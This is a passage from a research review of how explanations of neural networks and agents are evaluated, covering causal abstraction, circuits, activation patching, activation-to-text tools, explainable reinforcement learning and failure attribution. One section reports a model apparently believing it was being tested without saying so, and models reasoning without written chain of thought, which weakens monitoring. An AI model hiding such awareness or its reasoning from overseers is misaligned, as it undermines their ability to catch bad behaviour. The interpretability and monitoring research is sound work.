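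A high NSG does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model predicts many drownings whenever ice cream sales are high and ignores the temperature, but explains its forecasts by citing hot weather. Half of all days are hot, and sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. Without the explanation, a simulator that always predicts a high forecast is right half the time. A simulator that believes the explanation and goes by temperature is right 90% of the time, so the false explanation has an NSG of 80%.

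Suppose a model bases its forecast on sales, but a simulator predicts that forecast from temperature, which is correlated with sales. An evaluator could expose the error by changing the temperature while keeping sales the same. The forecast would stay the same, but the simulator would predict a change. Real records, like those in the NSG study, preserve such correlations. Artificial edits can break them but may produce unrealistic inputs, so a careful evaluation needs both. It should also report how much more the system's own explanation improves predictions than one written by another model.

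Even then, prediction tests only how answers vary with inputs. The two refund agents make the same decision in every case, so any explanation gets the same NSG for both, even though only one opens the delivery record. To tell the agents apart, an evaluator has to look at what happens between the request and the decision.

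## Checking explanations against a model's internal computation

When an agent looks up its facts one at a time, its log shows whether it opened the delivery record. There is no such log when a network receives all three facts in one prompt, so researchers have to find out how it combined them by changing its activations and seeing what happens to the decision.

### Causal abstraction

The main framework for these experiments is causal abstraction. An evaluator proposes a simple structural causal model as an account of the network and maps each of its variables to part of the network's internal state. If the account is right, changing a variable in the simple model and changing the matching part of the network will produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues show that many other methods, including LIME, are special cases of this framework.

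Suppose a company trains a network to decide refunds by the usual rule. One account of the network adds an intermediate variable, B, for "late and a member":

- B = L and M
- A = D or B

In a rival account, the model first works out "damaged or late" and "damaged or a member", then approves if both are true. Both accounts lead to the same decision in all eight cases, just as the two refund agents do.

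An evaluator who suspects that 20 particular neurons store B can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the state it has on another input:

1. Choose a base request, in which an intact item arrived late for a member. Here B is 1 and the network approves.
2. Choose a source request, in which a damaged item arrived on time for a non-member. Here B is 0, but the network approves because of the damage.
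3. Run the source request and record the values of the 20 neurons.
4. Run the base request with the recorded values in those neurons, and let the rest of the network continue as normal.
5. Make the same change in the simple model. D is still 0, as in the base request, and B is now 0, as in the source request, so the model predicts a refusal.

If the account is right, the network will refuse, even though it normally approves both requests. If the neurons stored the final decision instead of B, the network would approve, because it approved the source request.

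Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarizes many such swaps:

IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's / all swaps tried

A high IIA can be misleading. The eight combinations of facts form 64 base-source pairs. The next table gives the IIA of the "late and a member" account, depending on what the 20 neurons actually store.

| What the neurons store | IIA over all 64 swaps | IIA over the 12 swaps that should change the decision |
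|---|---|---|
| Late and a member | 100% | 100% |
| Late | 88% | 50% |
| Nothing that affects the decision | 81% | 0% |
| The final decision | 63% | 75% |

Neurons that do nothing score 81%, mainly because half of the base requests involve damage, which guarantees approval whatever the evaluator swaps. Evaluators should therefore report the score an irrelevant location would get, and separately report results for the swaps that should change the output.

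### Where an account works and where it fails

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also do other things. Distributed alignment search is a common way to find the variable. It trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few of the rotated dimensions has the effect the explanation predicts.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this search on a copy of GPT-2 small trained on a logic task with the same form as the refund rule. In refund terms, one location seemed to store the final decision, with an IIA of about 0.78. But a location that stored only the damage would score 0.81 by the arithmetic above, so 0.78 is weak evidence that this location stores the decision.

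Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs into groups within which almost every swap worked in both directions. In one group, the "late and a member" condition was always false, so the decision depended on damage alone. This suggested that the account was missing a variable, B. When they added B, they found a location that matched it almost perfectly, and repeating the procedure split B into its two parts. They conclude that the network uses the "late and a member" account and not the competing one. The near-perfect match supports this conclusion but doesn't rule out that another account also fits.

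The same method can reveal failures that an average would hide. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a list of ten people and what each had done, then asked a question such as who had filled a cup. They tested the explanation that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the test in both directions. The explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for the positions in between.

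An explanation can also score well because it specifies very little about the computation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The explanation that a layer already stores the total scored perfect accuracy at every layer, including early ones where the network still represented the numbers separately. The search for the total could use 256 dimensions, enough to carry everything about the inputs that affected the answer, so swapping those dimensions between inputs also swapped the answers.

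Accounts with intermediate steps, such as adding the first two numbers before the third, were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different accounts apply to different inputs and used the trivial account for the rest. They report both IIA and the share of inputs that a non-trivial account covers. This is better than reporting IIA alone, because an evaluator can always raise IIA by applying the trivial account to more inputs.

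### Circuits

Other researchers look for a circuit, a subnetwork that they think carries out a task. In a standard example, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who studied this task in a 2023 paper, proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F a measure of how well a set of components does the task with everything else switched off:

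- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K such that also removing v after K makes a large difference to F.

"Faithfulness" here means only that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere. Suppose all three refund facts hold and a circuit contains only the path that handles damage. The circuit is faithful because it approves the refund, as the whole network does. But it is incomplete, because if the evaluator removes the damage path from both, the circuit refuses while the network still approves because of the late delivery and membership.

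Minimality avoids the main fault of the but-for test. In a circuit with both paths, removing only the damage path changes nothing, but removing it when the other path is already gone leads to a refusal, so the damage path belongs in the circuit.

Real networks also have backups. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. When they switched off the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over. Their circuit had 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, so in practice evaluators can check completeness on only a sample of them.

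The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits and variables on four tasks and five models. It scores circuits of many sizes and distinguishes circuits that do the task well from circuits that match the whole model's behavior, including its mistakes. Explaining the model requires the second kind. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect on the output or trained a mask to select connections. For finding variables, distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

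### Scoring a written explanation by activation patching

These tests evaluate accounts that researchers write in the form of a causal model or a circuit. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activations to score the sentences that a model writes about its own answer. Their method, Causal Faithfulness, has five steps:

1. Have the model answer a question and then explain its answer.
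2. Replace a few words so that the right answer changes. For example, "He put an elephant in the fridge" makes little sense, but changing "elephant" to "turkey" makes it sensible.
3. Run the model on the altered question, but copy in the internal state from the original run at one word and one layer. Record how far this restores the probability of the original answer. Repeat for every word from the altered ones onwards and every layer.
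4. Do the same for the probability of the original explanation, averaging over its words.
5. Compare the two sets of effects using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Copying states between runs in this way is called activation patching. For example, suppose restoring the states for damage, lateness and membership raises the probability of the refund agent's answer by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of its explanation by 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The score is then (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (√0.38 × √0.18), or about 0.80.

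Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2 on 100 examples from each of three tasks.

| Model | Common-sense questions | Whether one sentence follows from another | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2B chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9B base | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9B chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 27B chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

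The chat models, which had extra training to follow instructions, scored higher than the base models of the same size in all nine comparisons. Yeo and colleagues conclude that this training makes explanations more faithful. But only the base models' prompts included worked examples, three in each, so the prompts could account for part of the difference.

Patching has an advantage over SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank had used to compare answers with explanations in a similar way. When Yeo and colleagues changed the words that determined the right answer, patching rated those words as more important than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP often did not. They attribute SHAP's failures to the unnatural inputs it creates by removing words. However, patching needs a separate run for every word and layer, or about 2,000 runs for 50 words in a 40-layer model. The replacement text must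 also have as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the original.

More seriously, the Causal Faithfulness score doesn't depend directly on what the explanation means. "I approved because of the damage" and "I approved despite the damage" could draw on the same internal states and get similar scores, though only one can be true. A true explanation could also score low, because writing a sentence requires computation that choosing an answer doesn't. The score therefore measures whether an answer and its explanation depend on the same parts of the network, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than its name suggests.

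### Several accounts can pass

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and check how many passed the usual tests. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would pass.

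Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an account may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is convincing for some claims. If setting 20 neurons to a certain state reliably causes a refusal, an engineer can use that fact whichever account of the refund network is right. But if the claim is that the network combines lateness with membership before it considers damage, a rival account that passes the same test undermines it. Evaluators should state which kind of claim they are making, and if it is about the order of steps, they should also test the most plausible rival accounts.

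### Mappings that do the work themselves

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2025. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an evaluator can match any network to any algorithm if any mapping is allowed. In one experiment with such mappings, an account of the Mary and John task reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

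A swap can succeed even when the network doesn't do the computation that the explanation attributes to it, because a flexible mapping can do that computation instead. Suppose a layer stores lateness and membership separately and never combines them. A complicated mapping could compute "late and a member" from the two, change the result, and convert it back into the layer's activations. The swap would succeed even though only the mapping combines lateness and membership.

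Allowing only simple mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, helps. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables in a simple form, so a correct account will fail if a network stores one in a more complicated form. Even a rotation can be too permissive if it covers enough dimensions, as the adding experiment showed. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the account passes there too, its score is not evidence of what the network learned.

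### Testing the tests on systems with known structure

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a large language model works, so a disputed score for an explanation is hard to check. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore used ten systems whose correct explanations are known. These include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s computer chip, and a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) whose weights a compiler had set to carry out a sorting program. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and several broken ones, then tested more than 30 metrics to see whether each could tell the correct one from the others.

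Metrics that compare only outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, though some did better than others. In six further experiments, each with a subtle error planted in an explanation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two of the errors.

The paper introduces a measure called Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which detected all six errors. CAE is the average distance between the simple model's prediction after an intervention and the system's behavior after the matching intervention, so zero means a perfect match. Unlike IIA as people usually calculate it, CAE can change several variables at once and set them to any possible value. It also scrambles the parts of the system that the account leaves out. For example, under an account of the refund network in which the customer's postcode is irrelevant,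 scrambling the neurons that the account leaves out should not change the decision. Without this scrambling, CAE missed two of the six errors.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad account. The number depends mainly on how often the account is wrong. In the sorting program, an error that affected one input in ten took about 25 interventions to detect, so, in proportion, an error that affects one in 1,000 would take about 2,500.

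These results are a good reason not to rely on IIA alone, but they are limited evidence about language models. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and it was built from a known program instead of trained on data. Scrambling can also push a system into states that don't normally occur, which in one experiment made correct accounts look worse. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a mapping contrived to fit can still pass CAE, so CAE reduces but does not solve the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

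### Statistical guarantees for intervention scores

An evaluator who tries a few thousand swaps, watches the score and stops when it looks good may report a number that is partly luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, also from July, addresses this by treating the score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard 95% margin of error is:

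√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

For 1,000 swaps this margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if the measured IIA is 90%, the true value could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The formula isn't valid if the evaluator keeps checking the result and uses it to decide when to stop. For that case, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the evaluator looks. The simplest kind is still wide after 5,000 swaps, at 4.6 points. A better kind narrows faster when the results vary little, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

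Evaluators often want to focus on cases where an explanation seems to fail, which would normally bias the average score. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to the cases that evaluators sample more often. The method made failures easier to find, but it could double the number of tests needed to confirm a high score for an explanation that was already accurate.

The experiments also show how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, then compared the smaller network with the original. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the swaps.

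Asiaee also tested circuits for the Mary and John task by giving GPT-2 small an altered prompt and restoring the circuit's original activations. The score is the share of the original preference for "Mary" that returns. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of it, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. With the better kind of confidence sequence, 357 tests were enough to certify that the larger circuit recovers at least 95%. But high recovery doesn't show that either circuit is complete in Wang's sense, since backup heads could do the same job. Asiaee notes more generally that the guarantees cover how precisely a score is estimated, not whether it measures the right thing.

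### Tools that translate activations into text

Researchers can also have a model describe activations in words, without first proposing an explanation themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes. They therefore count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation accurately from it.

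This standard has the same weakness as a flexible mapping. The two copies can learn to use words as a code, so that a false description still carries the information needed to rebuild the activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this in an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, which normally starts its training on another model's plausible guesses about what the activations mean. When training started on implausible statements instead, the autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the usual version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding is therefore not evidence that a description is true. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform that hosts these tools, warns that they can produce made-up descriptions and has asked researchers for evaluations that are harder to game.

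The tools have still been useful for finding things to investigate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, though, the same kind of tool didn't help simulators predict the effects of edits on ordinary behaviour.

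In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to describe a network's mechanisms in full, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading a chain of thought.

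Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The evidence supports this caution, but a monitor can still be useful if its descriptions are accurate often enough to direct attention to the right cases.

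## Evaluating explanations of an agent's actions

Most of the tests so far concern a single answer, but an agent's action is part of a sequence, and the reason for it often lies several steps ahead. The refund agent might ask a customer for a photo so that it can approve the refund later. An explanation of an action may therefore have to cover the agent's goal, the action's delayed effects and what other agents are doing. People also tend to ask for explanations when an agent does something they didn't expect, so they often want to know why it took one action rather than another.

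Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. They learn a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. As Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, these agents typically reduce everything they expect from an action to one number. "Going up is worth 9.84 and going down is worth 9.66" may be a faithful explanation, but it leaves out why going down is worse.

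### Action influence models

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used a form of structural causal model to explain reinforcement learning agents. Their main example was an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Its four actions are to build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack.

An action influence model is a causal graph in which each arrow belongs to an action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the agent's army, but only when the agent trains marines. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The method works as follows:

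1. The researchers draw the graph by hand.
2. While the agent trains, a regression fits the equations to records of what it did and what happened next.
3. To answer "Why this action?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports what the action changes immediately, the rewards and their direct causes, and leaves out the steps in between.
4. To answer "Why not that action?", it traces a chain for the other action too and reports the difference.

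To explain why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the method compares the one depot the agent has with an optimal number of three. The resulting explanation is that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

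| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None (video only) | 8.53 |
| Which variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, and the people who saw only the video scored barely higher. Counting "I don't know" as wrong hardly changed the averages, with the causal group making about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 and the video group about 4.2. The standard causal explanations did significantly better than both baselines, but the detailed version did not. No explanation significantly increased trust in the agent.

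*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this work and identifies a weakness in it. The equations describe the game, not the agent's policy, so the explanations give reasons why an action would be a good idea instead of why the agent chose it. The drowning forecast illustrated the same difference between two meanings of explanation. For an agent that plays well, the two are largely the same, and the equations predicted the StarCraft agent's next action 94.7% of the time. But if an agent habitually built useless depots, the method would still explain each one as a step towards destroying the enemy.

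### What an action makes possible

The distal paper also asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words. Their 240 explanations often mentioned a later action, such as training soldiers as the reason for building barracks. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that turns to ice, and the next day someone slips on it.

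A distal explanation includes the later action that the current one will enable. The method trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices and a neural network to predict the later action. It then uses a hand-drawn causal graph to remove irrelevant variables. For example, an explanation from an action influence model would be that the agent trains marines in order to have more units and destroy the enemy. The distal version would add that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training marines will enable it to attack.

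The tree predicted agents' actions more accurately than the equations did in all six test environments. In one of them, its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 69.7% for the equations. Imitating the policy therefore works better than modelling the game, though a tree can match an agent's choices without reflecting the reasons for them, as the example of the two refund agents shows.

In the user study, each of 90 participants saw three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation or none. The scenarios were a battle, a rescue mission, and a task in which the participant and the agent had to build something together. The table shows the share of correct answers.

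| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only when people worked with the agent. In that scenario, participants had to say what they should do next, not what the agent would do. An explanation that names the agent's next step helps a partner, which may account for the large difference. The result is therefore good evidence that distal explanations are useful for teamwork, but weaker evidence that they improve predictions in general.

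### Why the agent didn't do something else

Alabdulkarim and colleagues wanted to answer "why not?" questions without a hand-drawn graph. They trained a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward or punishment c:

U_c(state, action) = |reward from c| + γ × (the largest U_c available in the next state)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the penalty for falling down the stairs is 1 point and γ is 0.9, the influence of the stairs is 1 for the step onto them, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 the step before that. The method compares the average influences along the agent's route with those along the route the user expected. The resulting explanation might be that going up would bring the agent close to the stairs.

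In one study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down around obstacles, some of which were dangerous. The researchers designed the first round so that everyone would guess wrong and have something to learn. In the next two rounds, 18 of the 21 people who received the new explanations were right both times (86%), compared with 11 of the 20 who received none (55%). The figure was 67% for people who saw the agent's expected rewards and 63% for those who saw a heatmap of them, but the study was too small to establish that the new explanations were better than either.

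Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested whether the influence predictors behind the explanations could reproduce the agent's actions. Actions chosen by combining the predictors matched the agent's 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. So the predicted influences pointed to a different action about a quarter of the time.

### The world-model study

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) instead shows the user how the world would have had to differ for the agent to do what the user wanted. A forward world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The paper adds a reverse world model, trained on the same records in reverse order, which predicts the earlier state from the later one. The forward model predicts the result of the action the user wanted, and the reverse model works back from that result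 to a state in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees this state as an image.

They tested this on 70 people, using an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had learned only one fixed kitchen, so small changes caused it to fail. Everyone saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

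| What the researchers did | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanations helped significantly in every scenario, and participants took about as long with them as without. The researchers made the change themselves, so they know the right answer, which is an advantage of this design. In the hardest scenario, a missing object disrupted an agent that had memorized the room, even though the recipe didn't need that object. People most need an explanation in cases like this, where common sense suggests the change can't matter. Even with an explanation, nearly three quarters of participants got it wrong.

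The task also resembled a spot-the-difference puzzle, since participants could compare the real scene with the expected one. The results show that the images helped people find what had changed. To test whether the images were faithful, an evaluator would have to recreate each imagined scene and check whether the agent then took the desired action.

### AXIS

When several agents interact, the cause of one agent's action may be what another one did. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, study this in simulated traffic. Their method, AXIS, which they first released in 2025, has a language model run experiments in a simulator:

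1. A user asks a question, such as why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane.
2. AXIS describes the scene to the language model in text, including what each vehicle did.
3. The model sends the simulator one of four commands: "add" a vehicle, "remove" one, "whatif" (make a vehicle do something else from a certain time) or "what" (report what a vehicle was doing).
4. The simulator runs the command and returns the result as text.
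5. The model writes a provisional explanation, then either sends another command or stops. It has at most ten rounds.
6. The model writes a final explanation based on all the results.

In the lane-change example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and brakes to turn right. When AXIS removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When AXIS forces vehicle 0 to stay behind vehicle 1, the drive becomes slower and less safe. AXIS concludes that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly attributes the lane change to vehicle 1 moving ahead and creating space.

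In the same example, AXIS concludes that vehicle 2 had no influence after only querying its actions. Establishing that would require removing vehicle 2 from the simulation. Like other but-for tests, removing one vehicle at a time can miss overdetermination. The experiments can only be as accurate as the simulator's model of how the vehicles behave.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. They used another model, Claude 3.5, to evaluate the explanations instead of people. Claude compared each explanation with one by an expert and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell in the table shows the result for the language model alone, then the result with AXIS.

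| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison is biased towards AXIS. For each question, the researchers selected the AXIS explanation with the best combined score for correctness and preference across all rounds. They could not do this for the language model alone, which had no such rounds. Selecting the best of several noisy ratings raises the average even if the explanations are no better. If each explanation had an equal chance of a 3 or a 4, a single one would average 3.5 and the best of five would average 3.97. A fairer test would score only the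 final explanation, since that is what a user receives.

This problem affects the predictions less, but they rest on few cases. The percentages correspond to 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement on goals is three more correct answers. Across all five models, goal accuracy rose from 52% to 65%, compared with 56% when the evaluator saw no explanation. Accuracy on next actions rose only from 53% to 57%, and for the four models other than Llama it fell from 59% to 56%.

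Using a model as the evaluator makes the results further open to doubt. Claude often gave low preference ratings because an explanation lacked exact times or distances, which people might find unnecessary. It also seemed to make worse predictions from long explanations that mentioned many causes. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with people for comparison, which seems essential because model simulators often disagreed with people in Hong and Roth's experiment.

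AXIS also did poorly when drivers behaved irrationally or the cause was out of sight. In one scenario, a car stops because another driver has stopped on a priority road, which suggests that a third vehicle is approaching from behind a building. The language models either missed such hidden causes or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. They also never simulated irrational driving, so the simulator could not provide evidence about its effects.

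### Testing an explanation's own claims

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, by Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), introduces a benchmark that checks explanations against what the agent does. It uses three agents that play the game Crafter with different priorities: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of them may take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain either agent's choice. The 41 test cases include questions about why an agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword and when it will sleep.

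Scoring an explanation takes three steps:

1. An evaluator model turns the explanation into five hypotheses. Each consists of a claim, a change to the game and the action the agent should then take.
2. A program makes each change and runs the agent.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of hypotheses that predicted the right action.

If the explanation for an agent attacking zombies is that its health is high, one hypothesis might be that lowering its health will make it run away.

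Kim and colleagues also propose Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a method for writing explanations. A language model drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP, then splits the draft into separate claims. It tests the doubtful ones by editing the game and running the agent, and it removes or rewrites any claim that fails.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the explanation tools, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
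| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools but no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Explanations can get a nearly perfect fluency score even when predictions based on them are wrong 86% of the time. Testing claims helped a great deal, but more than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were still wrong. Merely asking the model to reflect on its draft didn't help. In a separate scoring run, the version with reflection and the unrevised draft both scored 0.18, while FAX scored 0.40. Qwen3-32B wrote both the explanations and the hypotheses. With a smaller evaluator from the same model family, FAX's score fell to 0.28 but was still the highest.

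Results on more familiar tasks show why the choice of agents matters. On three standard datasets, including one about diabetes, a language model that never examined the classifier being explained scored 0.74, above FAX's 0.70. It could guess what a sensible classifier would do. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell to 0.68 or lower, while FAX's stayed at about 0.7.

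Because the tests come from the explanation, different explanations lead to different tests. Kim and colleagues warn that an explanation describing a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one describing a broader policy. Suppose one explanation of the refund agent is that it approves damaged items, and another is that it approves damaged items and late deliveries. The narrow explanation passes every test of its claim. The broader one fails if a test involves an intact item that arrives late for a non-member. But if an evaluator tried all eight combinations of facts, and took the narrow explanation to mean "approve only if damaged", each explanation would correctly predict seven of the agent's decisions.

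This scoring may favor FAX, because its explanations can report the results of edits it has already tried, and the evaluator could turn those same edits into hypotheses. On the standard datasets, the researchers gave copied edits a weight of only 0.3, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. They also didn't compare FAX with a method that could run the agent equally often without targeting specific claims. Kim and colleagues suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of situations. If FAX had no access to those situations in advance, it couldn't raise its score by repeating results it had already obtained.

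## Evaluating diagnoses of an agent's failures

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which step caused an agent to fail, given the record of the failed run. If several agents worked together, the task also includes identifying the agent responsible.

Suppose an agent should refund a customer $30. It looks up the order, opens an outdated refund policy, calculates a refund of $40, pays it and emails the customer. A diagnosis could reasonably name the choice of policy, the calculation or the payment. An evaluator can decide which answers to accept by comparing the diagnosis with a human label, or by changing the step it names and running the agent again.

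### Scoring against human labels

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper calls an error decisive if correcting that action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest counts as decisive. By this definition, the refund agent's decisive error was opening the outdated policy.

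The definition is counterfactual, but the three expert annotators applied it by reading logs, not by rerunning the agents. The labeling took them 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways of having GPT-4o diagnose the failures. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step.

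People sometimes disagree about which step in a failed run should be corrected, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the diagnoses are bad. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently marked the earliest step worth correcting in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs.

Some automated methods also rely on imagined counterfactuals. *DeFA* (2026) has a model judge whether a correct action at each suspicious step would have led to success, then compares the step it chooses with the benchmark's label. Both the chosen step and the label rest on opinions about what would have happened.

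### The last-step shortcut

A rule can score well on some benchmarks without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failures by customer service agents for an airline and a shop. On three of the collection's five parts, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

The reason is how they labelled the runs. Most of these agents gave up, so no single action had put the goal out of reach. In those cases, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures to look for an action after which even the correct steps could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66. When they scored only failures with such an action, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

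The shortcut doesn't work everywhere. On the two parts of Who&When, the best fixed rule is right only 12% and 16% of the time, while the best published methods reach 28% and 52%. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting the gain over such a rule:

Positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever is best

On the part of the data where the last-step rule scored 88%, the paper's own method scored 53%, which is 35 points lower. A language model judge scored 41% on the same part, but 85% when instructed to count giving up as the decisive step. Most of its apparent errors therefore came from using a different definition of "decisive".

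### Why a rerun needs a control

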